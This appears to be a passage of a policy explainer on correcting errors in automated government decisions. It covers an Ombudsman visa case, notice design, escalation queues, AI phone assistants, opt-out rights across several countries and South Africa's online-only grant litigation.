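Reviewers will miss some errors, and the person affected is often the first to notice. Mr D, whose complaint the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, knew exactly what had gone wrong with his visa and had a tribunal decision to prove it. It still took him more than two months to get it fixed, and his family had no income in the meantime.

### How Mr D lost his visa

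The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, a foreign citizen who lives in Australia with his wife and two children. He applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa, which lets someone stay in the country lawfully while they wait for a decision. The Department of Home Affairs refused him protection, and he appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal split the family's case between two of its divisions and declined his request to hear the matters together. The first division found in his favour, setting aside the refusal and sending his application back to the department to decide again. Three months later, the second division dealt with his wife's application and found that it had no jurisdiction over his, because the first division had already decided it.

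The department recorded both outcomes, but for the second it left out why the tribunal had no jurisdiction. Under the migration regulations, a bridging visa can end if the holder did not appeal properly. The department's system applied that rule to the incomplete entry and automatically cancelled Mr D's visa in October 2023. His employer suspended him.

One official with the right authority could have prevented or ended the problem at any of six points.

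| Point | What happened | What one official could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the second tribunal outcome | Staff left out the reason | Entered the reason |
| Cancelling the visa | The system cancelled it automatically | Compared the entry with the first outcome, already on file |
| Mr D's lawyer sends the tribunal decision | The department told Mr D to apply for a new visa | Read the decision and revoked the cancellation |
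| First new application | The department rejected it, wrongly stating that he had no live application for a longer-term visa | Looked up the protection application |
| Second new application | The department rejected it because the cancellation still stood | Asked whether the cancellation was lawful |
| Complaints about the error and the lost income | Staff replied that nobody could review the decision, and that he should stop making fresh complaints | Passed the case to someone who could revoke the cancellation |

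A third application succeeded. The department's feedback unit then wrote that his visa status "has been corrected" and that it trusted this resolved the matter. The department did not apologise until the Ombudsman recommended it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the second rejection factually correct but unreasonable, because the cancellation still stood but was itself unlawful. An official who checked only the rejection would have found no error. Mr D needed someone who could go back to the original entry, but each new application sent him to someone who looked at the latest form instead.

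The department accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including a review of how it records tribunal outcomes and why the correction took so long. The investigation covered a single complaint, so it doesn't show how many other people lost visas because of incomplete records.

### What a notice must contain

A good notice would have shortened this dispute, because the case depended on one missing fact. If the department had written, "We are cancelling your visa because our records show that you did not make a valid appeal", Mr D's lawyer could have answered with one document. So a notice has to state the decision, the rule and facts the agency relied on, and where each fact came from.

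But Mr D's lawyer did send the document, and it made no difference. So a notice also needs to explain how to correct a fact, who can change the result, and by when they will reply. It should say what happens in the meantime, which for Mr D meant whether he could go to work the next morning.

Here is a notice for an invented case, in which a program has found that a carer's mother has moved into a nursing home.

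> 9 June
>
> Dear Mr Novak,
>
> We plan to stop your carer's allowance of A$520 a fortnight on 30 June.
>
> The allowance is for people who care for someone at home. On 2 June, Hillview nursing home told us that your mother moved in on 28 May. We do not know whether she has moved there permanently. A computer program compared Hillview's record with your claim. No official has looked at your case yet.
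>
> Under section 14 of the Carers Act, we can keep paying you if your mother is at Hillview for nine weeks or less. If her stay will be that short, or if she never moved in, please call 5550 0142 by 23 June. You do not need to send documents first.
>
> The person who answers can put the change on hold immediately. A carer's allowance officer will then decide within two working days whether to keep paying you.
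>
> While the change is on hold, we will pay you as usual. If your mother has moved permanently, you may have to repay anything we pay you after 30 June.
>
> A friend, relative or adviser can call for you. If you disagree with the officer's decision, you can appeal to the tribunal for free.

The most useful sentence in the letter is in the second paragraph, where the agency admits that it does not know whether the move is permanent. This tells Mr Novak which fact to supply. It would also make an official at the agency wonder why the program was about to stop a payment without knowing that fact. Under Robodebt, the same candour would have required the agency to admit in its letters that it did not know which weeks Leah had worked.

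In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) study food-benefit notices in California and argue that the reasons an agency gives must be legally valid as well as readable. In one of their cases, San Diego County ended a person's benefits because gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. That was a valid reason, but the person also needed the figures to check it. The county had counted US$728.11 in wages and US$1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, against a limit of US$2,082.

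Their software uses a language model to translate the regulations and the notice into formal logic, and a second program to check whether the two are consistent. They tested it on 50 cases, each in its original form and again with the outcome reversed so that the reasons no longer supported the decision. It classified about 98% of these correctly, but was much less reliable at identifying which provision the notice had broken, especially for income rules. Reversing the outcome also creates an unusually obvious error. An agency could use a tool like this to catch notices that cite the wrong rule before it posts them. The tool would not have helped Mr D if it had taken its facts from the department's own record, because the rule was real and the only problem was that the record was incomplete.

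Some people will not be able to use even a good notice. In *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (Wallace, 2026), a submission to Australia's privacy regulator, disability organisations asked for explanations in accessible formats such as Easy Read, which pairs short sentences with pictures. They also wanted agencies to ask people whether they had understood. Agencies can do this better by phone than by letter, so an agency about to stop someone's income should try calling as well as writing.

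### What the law requires agencies to explain

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt, and other laws can restrict the right further.

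The article gives no right to have the decision changed. It might not help someone in Mr D's position at all, because the program that cancelled his visa seems to have applied a fixed rule, which the Act does not cover.

It is unclear whether people can use the Article 86 right yet. The law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. But the delay proposed in 2025, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), covered only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the new law did not delay have applied since 2 August 2026.

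If the final delay follows the proposal, the rules that define a high-risk system will not apply until late 2027, but people may already have a right to an explanation. Few would know to ask for one, because agencies would not yet have to tell people that a high-risk system was involved. An agency that writes proper notices has little reason to care whether a court would decide that the right already applies.

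Australia's new duty covers more software but gives individuals less. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and many businesses must list in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their programs make alone, the kinds they help with, and the kinds of personal information they use. The duty applies if a decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and a program uses that person's information to make the decision or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.

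The duty covers rule-based software, so it would have covered Robodebt, and it can cover spreadsheets, depending on their role. In an example from the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), the duty would cover a formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline and largely determines who gets a call back first, but not one that only works out a caller's age. The duty still applies when an official makes the final decision if the program's output substantially influences that official, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, which summarises the OAIC's September guidance.

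The OAIC acknowledges that the duty gives people no right to be notified, to request information or to contest a decision. Western Australia has gone further since 1 July 2026, requiring public bodies to notify people when they automate significant decisions about them, explain how the automation works if asked, and let people request human intervention. Under the federal duty, Mr D might have learned from a privacy policy that software can cancel bridging visas using tribunal outcomes, but not what the department had recorded about his own case.

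### When applicants have to guess

Canada already publishes much more about its visa software than Australia's new duty requires, yet applicants still struggle to understand their results. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official impact assessment of the system for sorting visitor visa applications with posts from five Reddit immigration forums. The researchers collected 3,227 posts and closely studied the roughly 5% that were specifically about these visas.

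The system uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow, and outside reviewers praised it for transparency. When they suggested trying more complex models, the immigration department kept the tree partly because it was easier to explain. Applicants saw none of this. One poster described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. An officer refused the visa because the friend's finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", and the poster asked whether the C$1,500 he had declared was not enough.

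The refusal letter gave a reason but no amount, so people compared refusals to work out how much money an officer would consider enough. Das and colleagues point out that comparing refusals helps people with common circumstances more than those with unusual ones, who find few similar cases to learn from. It may also tempt applicants to present their finances misleadingly, which would mean more checks and longer waits for everyone.

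The study found a similar gap between the department's assessment and people's concerns about delay. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none, but one woman wrote on Reddit that she was trying to get her parents a visa before her baby arrived in November.

Applicants who post on Reddit are not typical, and those who got a visa quickly have less reason to post. Officers make every refusal, not the software, so much of the frustration is about officers' letters. That is still a good reason to explain individual decisions as well as models. An officer who wrote "we could not see how you would pay for your onward ticket" would have answered the question on Reddit without revealing anything about the decision tree.

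### Designing the escalation path

Mr D sent the department two applications and then a complaint, and each time staff treated him according to the form he had used. An escalation desk should instead sort cases by the harm people will suffer while they wait. Each agency should adapt the suggested limits below to its own service.

| Tier | Harm while waiting | What the first person can do | Decision within |
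|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Loss of income, housing, care, medicine, or the right to stay or work | Pause the effect immediately | 2 working days |
| Serious | A reduced payment, or a debt that the agency has not started to collect | Pause the reduction or any collection | 10 working days |
| Routine | A wrong detail that has no effect yet | Correct it if the evidence is clear | 20 working days |

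The third column is the most important. Staff who answer the phone need the power to stop the damage until someone else decides the case, but they don't need the power to decide it themselves, which may require legal training. For a benefit, this means continuing the payment. For a bridging visa that ends automatically by law, it might mean granting a short replacement the same day, a power Parliament may need to create.

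Some callers will falsely claim to be desperate once they learn that this stops a deduction, but staff can ask a few fixed questions, such as whether the caller can pay this week's rent, and a second official can check a sample of the pauses. If staff wrongly pause a suspension, the agency loses a few days of payments, some of which it can recover. A suspension should stay in place if pausing it would endanger other people, for example if the agency has suspended a childminder's licence over a safety report. A senior official should decide those cases just as quickly.

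When the desk misses a deadline, the case should move automatically to a more senior official, and the pause should continue so that the agency's delay doesn't harm the person. The official who takes the case must be able to reopen the earliest decision in the chain, even if it was a data entry made by another team. An official who could reconsider only the latest refusal would have correctly turned Mr D down again.

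Lawyers, charities and other advocates need a direct way to contact the agency about errors, since they often recognise them faster than it does. Mr D's lawyer, for example, produced the decisive document at the start. But an advocates' line should use the same tiers as the public one, or people with a lawyer will be helped before people in greater need. Front-line staff should also be able to escalate a mistake they notice, even if the person affected has not complained. In Wallace, the disability organisations' submission proposed sending a case to a human when it resembles ones that people have successfully appealed.

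### How waiting times create queues

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, states that L = λW, where L is the average number of people in a queue, λ (lambda) is the average number who join it each week, and W is the average number of weeks each person spends in it. It holds for any queue that is stable over time, whatever order staff handle cases in.

Suppose a service receives 600 escalations a week. If each takes three weeks to resolve, 1,800 people (600 × 3) are waiting at any moment. Cutting that time to two working days, or 0.4 of a five-day week, would reduce the queue to 240 (600 × 0.4).

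Staff close 600 cases a week in both situations, so the slow service receives no more work than the fast one. It just has an old backlog that it never clears. To get from 1,800 open cases to 240, it has to close a one-time extra 1,560. If temporary staff raised the total closed to 700 a week, this would take about 16 weeks, and the usual staff could then keep up as before.

The faster service may even need fewer staff, because people call again while they wait. If each person waiting calls once a week, the slow service answers 1,800 extra calls and the fast one 240. Mr D made three applications and several complaints about one error, and officials had to spend time on each.

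An agency can also make pauses cheaper by deciding faster. If everyone in the queue keeps a payment of A$400 a week and half turn out not to be entitled to it, a queue of 1,800 people results in A$360,000 of overpayments a week, compared with A$48,000 for a queue of 240.

Little's law uses averages, which can hide how long the most urgent cases wait. Suppose 600 cases arrive each week, of which 150 are urgent and take two working days, 250 are serious and take two weeks, and 200 are routine and take four weeks. Then 60 + 500 + 800 = 1,360 people are waiting at any time. The average wait is about 2.3 weeks, even though every urgent case met its limit. A service that left urgent cases for weeks and rushed the routine ones could report a better average. Managers should therefore publish the waiting time for each tier and the longest current wait.

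A faulty rule can send an escalation desk more cases than its staff can close. If 650 cases arrive each week and staff can close only 600, the queue grows by 50 a week and the desk will eventually miss any response-time target. Hiring more staff is slow, so when many callers report the same fault, the desk needs a direct line to the system owner, who can switch off the rule causing the cases. HMRC was still opening thousands of enquiries a week while eligible parents filled its phone lines.

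### AI phone and chat assistants

An AI assistant can answer immediately at any hour, which would help people whose calls would otherwise go unanswered. But it can also tell someone like Mr D to apply again, as staff did. There is little published evidence on how well assistants in live public services pass people to humans, so the rules suggested here are based mainly on failures that did not involve AI.

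An assistant should hand over to a human whenever a caller asks for one, disputes a decision or a record, or describes a harm in the urgent tier. The organisations behind Wallace would add anyone who says that a disability, a health condition or a language barrier prevents them from using the system or completing a form. An assistant should also hand over when it cannot find an official source for its answer, or when the caller has asked the same question twice. Callers should not have to prove that they need a human. Someone who chooses a human from the outset, without a problem to report, is opting out.

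At night, when no staff are available, the agency could let the assistant pause a suspension by itself and book a call for the morning. This follows the same logic as letting software approve applications but not refuse them. The worst likely result is that someone keeps a payment for an extra day or two.

When the assistant passes a case to an official, it should send the full conversation as well as any AI summary of it, the documents the person sent, the decision record and the tier. The person should see what the assistant is passing on and be able to correct it. The time limit has to start with the person's first message to the assistant. Otherwise, an agency could keep someone in the chat for a week and still meet a two-day target.

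People also need to know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. In the EU, the AI Act's rules on informing users have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. In Australia, chatbots count as computer programs under the new privacy duty, but the duty may not cover an assistant that only answers questions, because it applies only where there is a decision.

The agency should answer for its assistant's advice as it would for an employee's. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal took this approach with a private company. It rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A public agency is in a harder position because it often cannot pay a benefit that the law does not allow, even if its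 assistant said it would. Pintarich's experience with the tax office suggests that courts will not always hold an agency to its mistakes.

Where the law permits, the agency can at least treat the date of the chat as the date of the claim, so that a person who was wrongly told not to apply loses nothing by applying later. To do this, it must keep the conversation and give the person a copy or a reference number. The system owner should also search the stored conversations for the same wrong answer, because an assistant that misled one caller about the nine-week rule in Mr Novak's letter has probably misled others, most of whom will never call back.

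## Letting people opt out and keeping a human route

A caller who tells a benefits agency "I don't want to deal with a computer" could be refusing an AI assistant, a service that exists only online, a decision that software makes alone, or the use of their records for data matching and risk scores. An agency that offers "an opt-out" without saying which of these it covers may connect the caller to a person who can only read out the software's decision.

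| What the person refuses | What the agency can offer instead | Who should be able to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | A person on the phone or at a desk, or an ordinary web form | Anyone, at any time |
| A digital-only service | The same application by phone, on paper or in person | Anyone |
| A decision by software alone | An official who can reach a different result | Anyone facing a refusal or a loss, and anyone at all if the decision calls for judgment |
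| Data matching or risk scoring | Another way to prove the same fact | Anyone with a reason to distrust the data, but without an exemption from checks |

Opting out of software that only applies a formula achieves little, because an official would use the same calculator. Leah needed a person to check the income figure before the program used it, not to repeat the calculation.

Fraud checks are different because people who are breaking the rules have the most reason to opt out. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 claimants are breaking the rules, and that 80% of them opt out of data matching, along with 1% of the honest claimants. The agency would lose its best chance of finding 1,600 of the 2,000. But 62% of the 2,580 people who opted out would be breaking the rules, so the agency would have strong reason to investigate all of them, leaving the 980 honest people who opted out for more privacy with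 less than if they had stayed in.

An agency can still let people choose how they prove a fact. Someone who shares a bank account with a sister could bring statements to an official and explain which deposits are whose. That costs more than an automated check, but it doesn't let cheats escape scrutiny.

### From refusing to challenging in European and UK law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The court also held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

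The UK kept the same right after Brexit. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the former UK text, which made exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that domestic law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments, because a parliament can pass a law that lets software decide. Even the old right therefore gave benefit claimants little power to insist that a human decide their case from the start.

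On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Organisations may now let software alone make most significant decisions, but they must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The UK regulator describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

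A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Software alone may make a significant decision that uses such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Disability benefits nearly always involve health data, so people who claim them keep something close to the old protection.

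Under the new right, human intervention happens only after the decision and only on request, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The organisation has a month to act, or up to three months if the request is complex. The Act does not require it to suspend the decision in the meantime. If a decision stopped Child Benefit for a family with two children, they would lose about £580 in three months at 2026-27 rates.

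It is also unclear how far the right covers simple software. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats approving or refusing a benefit or a visa as a decision with legal effect. But it says that a system makes no decision of its own when it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A program like the one that billed Leah could count as making a decision or as only applying a rule, because it analysed her income but did so by a fixed division.

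Both documents are drafts from March 2026. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also change by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, and therefore who has the right.

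Under the Act's separate rules for law enforcement, a police force can withhold the safeguards where necessary to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, whether or not the person asks. A benefits agency could make a similar promise for fraud checks. Claimants could not refuse the data match, but an official would have to examine each case before stopping any money.

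### Opt-outs in US and Australian policy

The Executive Office of the President's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, including government benefits. One of its five principles is that people should be able to opt out and use a human alternative where appropriate, and reach a human when the system fails. The Blueprint also says designers should seek people's permission before using their data, and use other privacy safeguards where that is impossible. It allows exceptions, particularly for law enforcement, and does not create rights that people can enforce in court.

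In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-24-10, which told federal agencies to offer a convenient and prominent opt-out from AI that affects people's rights, where practicable. The memorandum exempted AI that agencies use solely to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. An agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or if providing it would cause the agency undue hardship.

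M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025 and dropped the opt-out. It kept a duty to give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The US and the UK made much the same change within a year of each other. People in both countries have lost most of their say over whether software makes a decision about them, though they can still challenge the result.

Statement 10 of Australia's technical standard for government AI requires agencies to define feedback mechanisms, including an option to opt out of the AI system. A neighbouring criterion suggests phone, paper or a non-AI website for people who choose not to use AI. Neither criterion specifies whether opting out changes who makes the decision, so an agency could plausibly claim to comply by adding a button that closes the chatbot.

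### South Africa's online-only grant

Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant cannot opt out of the website or the automated checks. The grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with almost no income. When the government introduced it in May 2020, people could apply electronically or by any other means available. Regulations issued in April 2022 required everyone to apply online. People can still apply for the country's other means-tested grants at an office, with help from staff.

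The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against the population register and the tax, student aid and unemployment insurance databases. It also has banks report how much money came into each applicant's account. SASSA refuses anyone who received more than R624 in a month, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative. People had to appeal online too, and could not submit evidence that was missing from their original application.

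The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the government argued before the High Court of South Africa that applying online was quick and simple, and that people without a smartphone could borrow one from friends, relatives or their chief. Judge Leonard Twala called the argument about borrowing the chief's phone irrelevant. He wrote that many eligible people live in rural areas with poor networks and that some cannot use a computer.

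Twala ruled in January 2025 that the online-only requirement was unconstitutional, and remedied it by adding the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the regulation. He also struck down the database checks, the bank checks and the ban on new evidence. Allowing applications at an office would not have been enough by itself, because someone who applied there could still have lost the grant over a cousin's deposit.

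The ruling is more convincing on online applications than on automated checks. Twala agreed that a scheme this large needs safeguards against fraud, but without the checks the regulation leaves SASSA with little more than applicants' declarations and a questionnaire. The Treasury argued that the grant would then in effect become universal. The applicants in the case had proposed a narrower alternative, under which SASSA would ignore the bank results until it fixed specific faults, such as recording income that never arrived. Alternatively, an official could ask people about the deposits before refusing them the grant.

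It is hard to tell how many people the online form kept out. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames the new digital process for the drop in recipients. But the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and approvals recovered to 8.3 million by March 2023, after a court settlement raised the limit to R624. According to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), Gaffley is also a director of an organisation that the appeal court admitted to the case to argue about the risks of automation, so he is not a neutral observer.

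There is better evidence that the checks were inaccurate. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the applicants cited a 2021 research report estimating that SASSA wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the 2022 rules. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reported the applicants' more recent figures of a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. A tribunal that can consider only the original information will tend to reach the same decision.

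The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. As Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026), Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The Treasury's lawyer pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres, email assistance and community outreach. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and its parent department, said the system held about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis".

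Van Eeden has a point about the checks. If officials spent five minutes a month on each of 15 million people, they would need 15 million hours a year, or roughly 8,800 full-time staff. But handling applications in person would be much less work. If a tenth of those people each needed 20 minutes with someone who typed their answers into the existing system, it would take 500,000 hours, or about 300 staff for one year. The Treasury estimates that the ruling could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, but that money would go on a larger grant and a higher income limit, so the estimate does not settle whether the state could offer in-person applications.

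The court had still not ruled by 25 November, three months after the hearing, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the SRD grant. The government has extended it to March 2028 and is holding back its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### When to offer the choice, and how

An agency can offer people a human decision either before the software decides or after. Suppose the software would approve 85% of 10,000 claims. If 3% of claimants opt out beforehand, officials decide 300 cases, about 255 of which the software would have approved in seconds. If the agency instead offers a human review to the 1,500 people the software turns down, officials spend their time only on people who could benefit from it.

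Offering the choice afterwards is therefore usually better, but only if the person loses nothing while they wait. A human review a month later does little for a tenant whose housing benefit stops on Monday. The agency should either delay the refusal until an official has reviewed it or keep paying in the meantime. When a decision calls for judgment, as with a care package, people should also be able to choose an official at the start, because a bad first assessment can influence every later one.

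Most services use software unless people ask for something else. A fairer form would ask everyone the same question, with both answers equally prominent: "A computer can usually decide this today. An official can decide it within ten working days. Which would you prefer?" It should not ask for a reason. People must also be able to choose the human route by phone or at a counter, because someone who cannot use the website cannot opt out through it.

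People who opt out will wait longer than those whose cases a program decides in seconds, but they should wait no longer than people whose cases the software refers to an official. The simplest way to ensure this is to put both groups in one queue. For example, ten officials who can each decide 50 cases a week can together keep up if the software refers 380 people to them each week and another 100 opt out. But if a manager gives all the opt-outs to one official, that official's queue grows by 50 people a week. After ten weeks, anyone who joins it faces a ten-week wait, while the other nine officials have time to spare.

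People's entitlement should run from the day they first asked, whichever queue they join. Otherwise, a claimant who chooses to deal with an official loses two weeks' rent.

### How many people opt out

Airports have offered a similar choice for years. Delta Air Lines reported in 2018 that fewer than 2% of the 25,000 passengers using its international terminal in Atlanta each week opted out of face recognition. Those passengers, fewer than 500 a week, could show their passports to a member of staff instead.

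The low figure only partly reflects approval. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the border agency's notices about face recognition were sometimes missing or out of date and gave travellers limited information about how to decline. Some passengers may not have known they could decline, and few people want to start a discussion at a boarding gate.

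The number of people who opt out can also jump. Patients in England can stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. More than a million did so in June 2021, after press coverage of a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. An agency that staffs its human route for 2% of users could be overwhelmed within weeks of a scandal, when people most need that route.

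Neither example is much of a guide to benefits, because showing a passport takes a few extra seconds and opting out of medical research does not delay anyone's treatment. An agency would learn more by offering the choice to a random sample of its own claimants, promising different waiting times, and counting how many opt out at each.

### Cost, and the risk of a worse decision

A 2012 UK government report estimated that a phone call cost about 20 times as much as a digital transaction, and a meeting about 50 times as much. The table applies the phone ratio to a service with 100,000 applications a year, at £1 per online application and £20 per phone application.

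| Share using the human route | Total cost | Average cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100,000 | £1.00 |
| 2% | £138,000 | £1.38 |
| 10% | £290,000 | £2.90 |
| 30% | £670,000 | £6.70 |
| 100% | £2,000,000 | £20.00 |

If 10% of people use the human route, the service costs nearly three times as much as it would with full automation, but still about a seventh of what it would with no automation. Actual costs won't track usage this closely, since an office costs almost as much to keep open for a few visitors as for many. However, the agency needs some of these staff anyway, for when the software is off.

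Accuracy is a stronger objection to a human route than cost. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared human experts with formulas in predicting things such as diagnoses and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in at least a third of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in only a few. People also tend to judge software harshly. In experiments from 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the human do worse.

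So some people who opt out will get a worse decision. An agency that knows its software is more accurate should tell people so, with figures, when they choose. But average accuracy doesn't show how well the software handles the cases that matter most here. Leah knew she had worked for only half the year, but the program lacked that information. A person with that kind of knowledge may be right to prefer an official, even if the software does better for most people.

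Offering the human route mainly after a refusal also limits the damage, because nobody gives up a correct approval and the official can see both the software's result and the person's explanation. If officials still make more mistakes than the software on these cases, the agency should improve their training or information before it considers closing the route.

### People who never ask

The hardest problem with offering a choice is that it helps only people who know about it, understand it and have the energy to use it. A confident graduate will find the phone number, but someone with depression, little education and no phone credit may stop applying.

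In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied the closure of local Social Security offices in the US. They found that the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The effect was largest among applicants with moderately severe conditions, little education and low previous earnings. These applicants could still apply by phone or travel to another office, but many evidently did not.

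Defaults can change behaviour far more than information does. In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea examined a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up, although both groups had the same right to join or leave.

An agency can offer some people help from a human official without waiting for them to ask. An official might phone everyone who abandons an online application or has had an automated decision overturned. Staff could visit areas with poor mobile coverage on a fixed day each month to take applications. The agency has to decide whom to include, and it will miss some people and bother others who were managing well.

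Some of those people would rather use the website, and may resent an agency that treats them as incapable because of their age or a diagnosis. They also need a way to opt out of the human route. The official who phones can offer to send a link, and the agency should record their preference so that they don't have to explain it again next year.

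## Building decisions so that errors can be undone

People who never ask for help can still get their money back if the agency finds and corrects its own mistakes. Whether it can do so depends largely on choices it made before issuing its first decision, such as how soon a result takes effect and whether the software keeps the data used to reach it.

### What there is to undo

A wrong decision leaves up to four things to reverse. The table shows them for Leah's debt.

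| What to reverse | In Leah's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Replace the averaged income with what she earned each fortnight | The next data transfer brings the old figure back |
| The legal decision | Set aside the finding that she owes A$5,200 | The agency may lack the power to reopen it |
| The money | Repay what the agency took from her benefit, tax refund or bank account | She gets it back years later, without interest |
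| The consequences | Make up for the missed rent and the loan she took out | Nobody can undo some of them |

An agency can reverse one of these and neglect the rest. Correcting Mr D's visa status let him work again but did not by itself return the wages he had lost. If an official cancels Leah's debt but leaves the averaged income on file, the next data match could raise the debt again.

Some harm from a wrong decision cannot be undone. A tenant who loses a flat can be compensated with the deposit on another, but cannot get the old one back once the landlord has let it to someone else. An older person who falls after losing home care may never walk unaided again. In 2018 the UK's Home Secretary acknowledged that the government might have wrongly removed or deported 83 people who had settled in Britain from the Caribbean decades earlier. At least 11 of them had died before officials could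 put it right.

A decision that looks reversible can have effects that cannot be undone. Canada's questionnaire asks how reversible a decision's effects are, and a design team can make that question more practical by asking how many weeks a tenant could go without a housing payment before losing the tenancy. The agency has that long to correct a mistake. If it cannot act that quickly, or if the decision itself does something irreversible, such as removing a person from the country, an official should check the evidence and speak to the person before the decision takes effect, because an appeal afterwards would come too late.

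### Delaying the effect

The simplest protection is to make the decision provisional. The software records a proposed date for stopping a payment, such as 30 June in the letter to Mr Novak, and the payment continues until then. If the letter comes back undelivered, the waiting period should start again, because the person has had no chance to object.

The agency can also use the waiting period to catch faults. If a program usually flags 300 payments to stop each week and one Monday flags 5,000, the system should hold the whole batch until the system owner has explained the jump. Nobody has lost any money at that point, so the agency can correct a fault by deleting the batch.

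Provisional approvals need more caution. Paying someone before the checks are finished gets them money quickly, but if the agency later asks for it back, they may have already spent it. The agency should say plainly that the payment is provisional and keep the provisional period short.

If the person objects, payments can continue until someone has decided the dispute. The best-known authority for this is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a US Supreme Court case about welfare recipients in New York City. The city gave people seven days' notice and let them reply in writing, but they could get a full hearing only after their money had stopped. The court ruled five to three that the constitution required a hearing before payments stopped, where recipients could speak, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. Justice William Brennan reasoned that stopping welfare during a dispute might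 deprive an eligible person of the means to live. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, predicted that a government unable to stop payments quickly would take longer to start them.

The ruling protects only people who already receive a benefit, so a first-time applicant still waits without money. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the same court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The result was different partly because those disability benefits did not depend on financial need. Congress later let people keep their disability payments during the early stages of an appeal if they ask promptly, although they may have to repay the money if they lose.

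That debt can frighten people who are in the right. An agency should tell them the most they could owe and let them choose a smaller payment in the meantime.

A capped rollout limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone notices it. HMRC opened about 2,000 Child Benefit enquiries in the first seven weeks of its 2025 rollout, or 286 a week, according to the National Audit Office's weekly figures. At that rate it would have opened about 3,700 by 26 October, instead of more than 23,000. But a cap helps only if the agency waits for results before raising it. HMRC gave families a month to reply, so people who received letters in late August still had time to respond when HMRC began expanding the rollout in mid-September.

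### Finding everyone and correcting the copies

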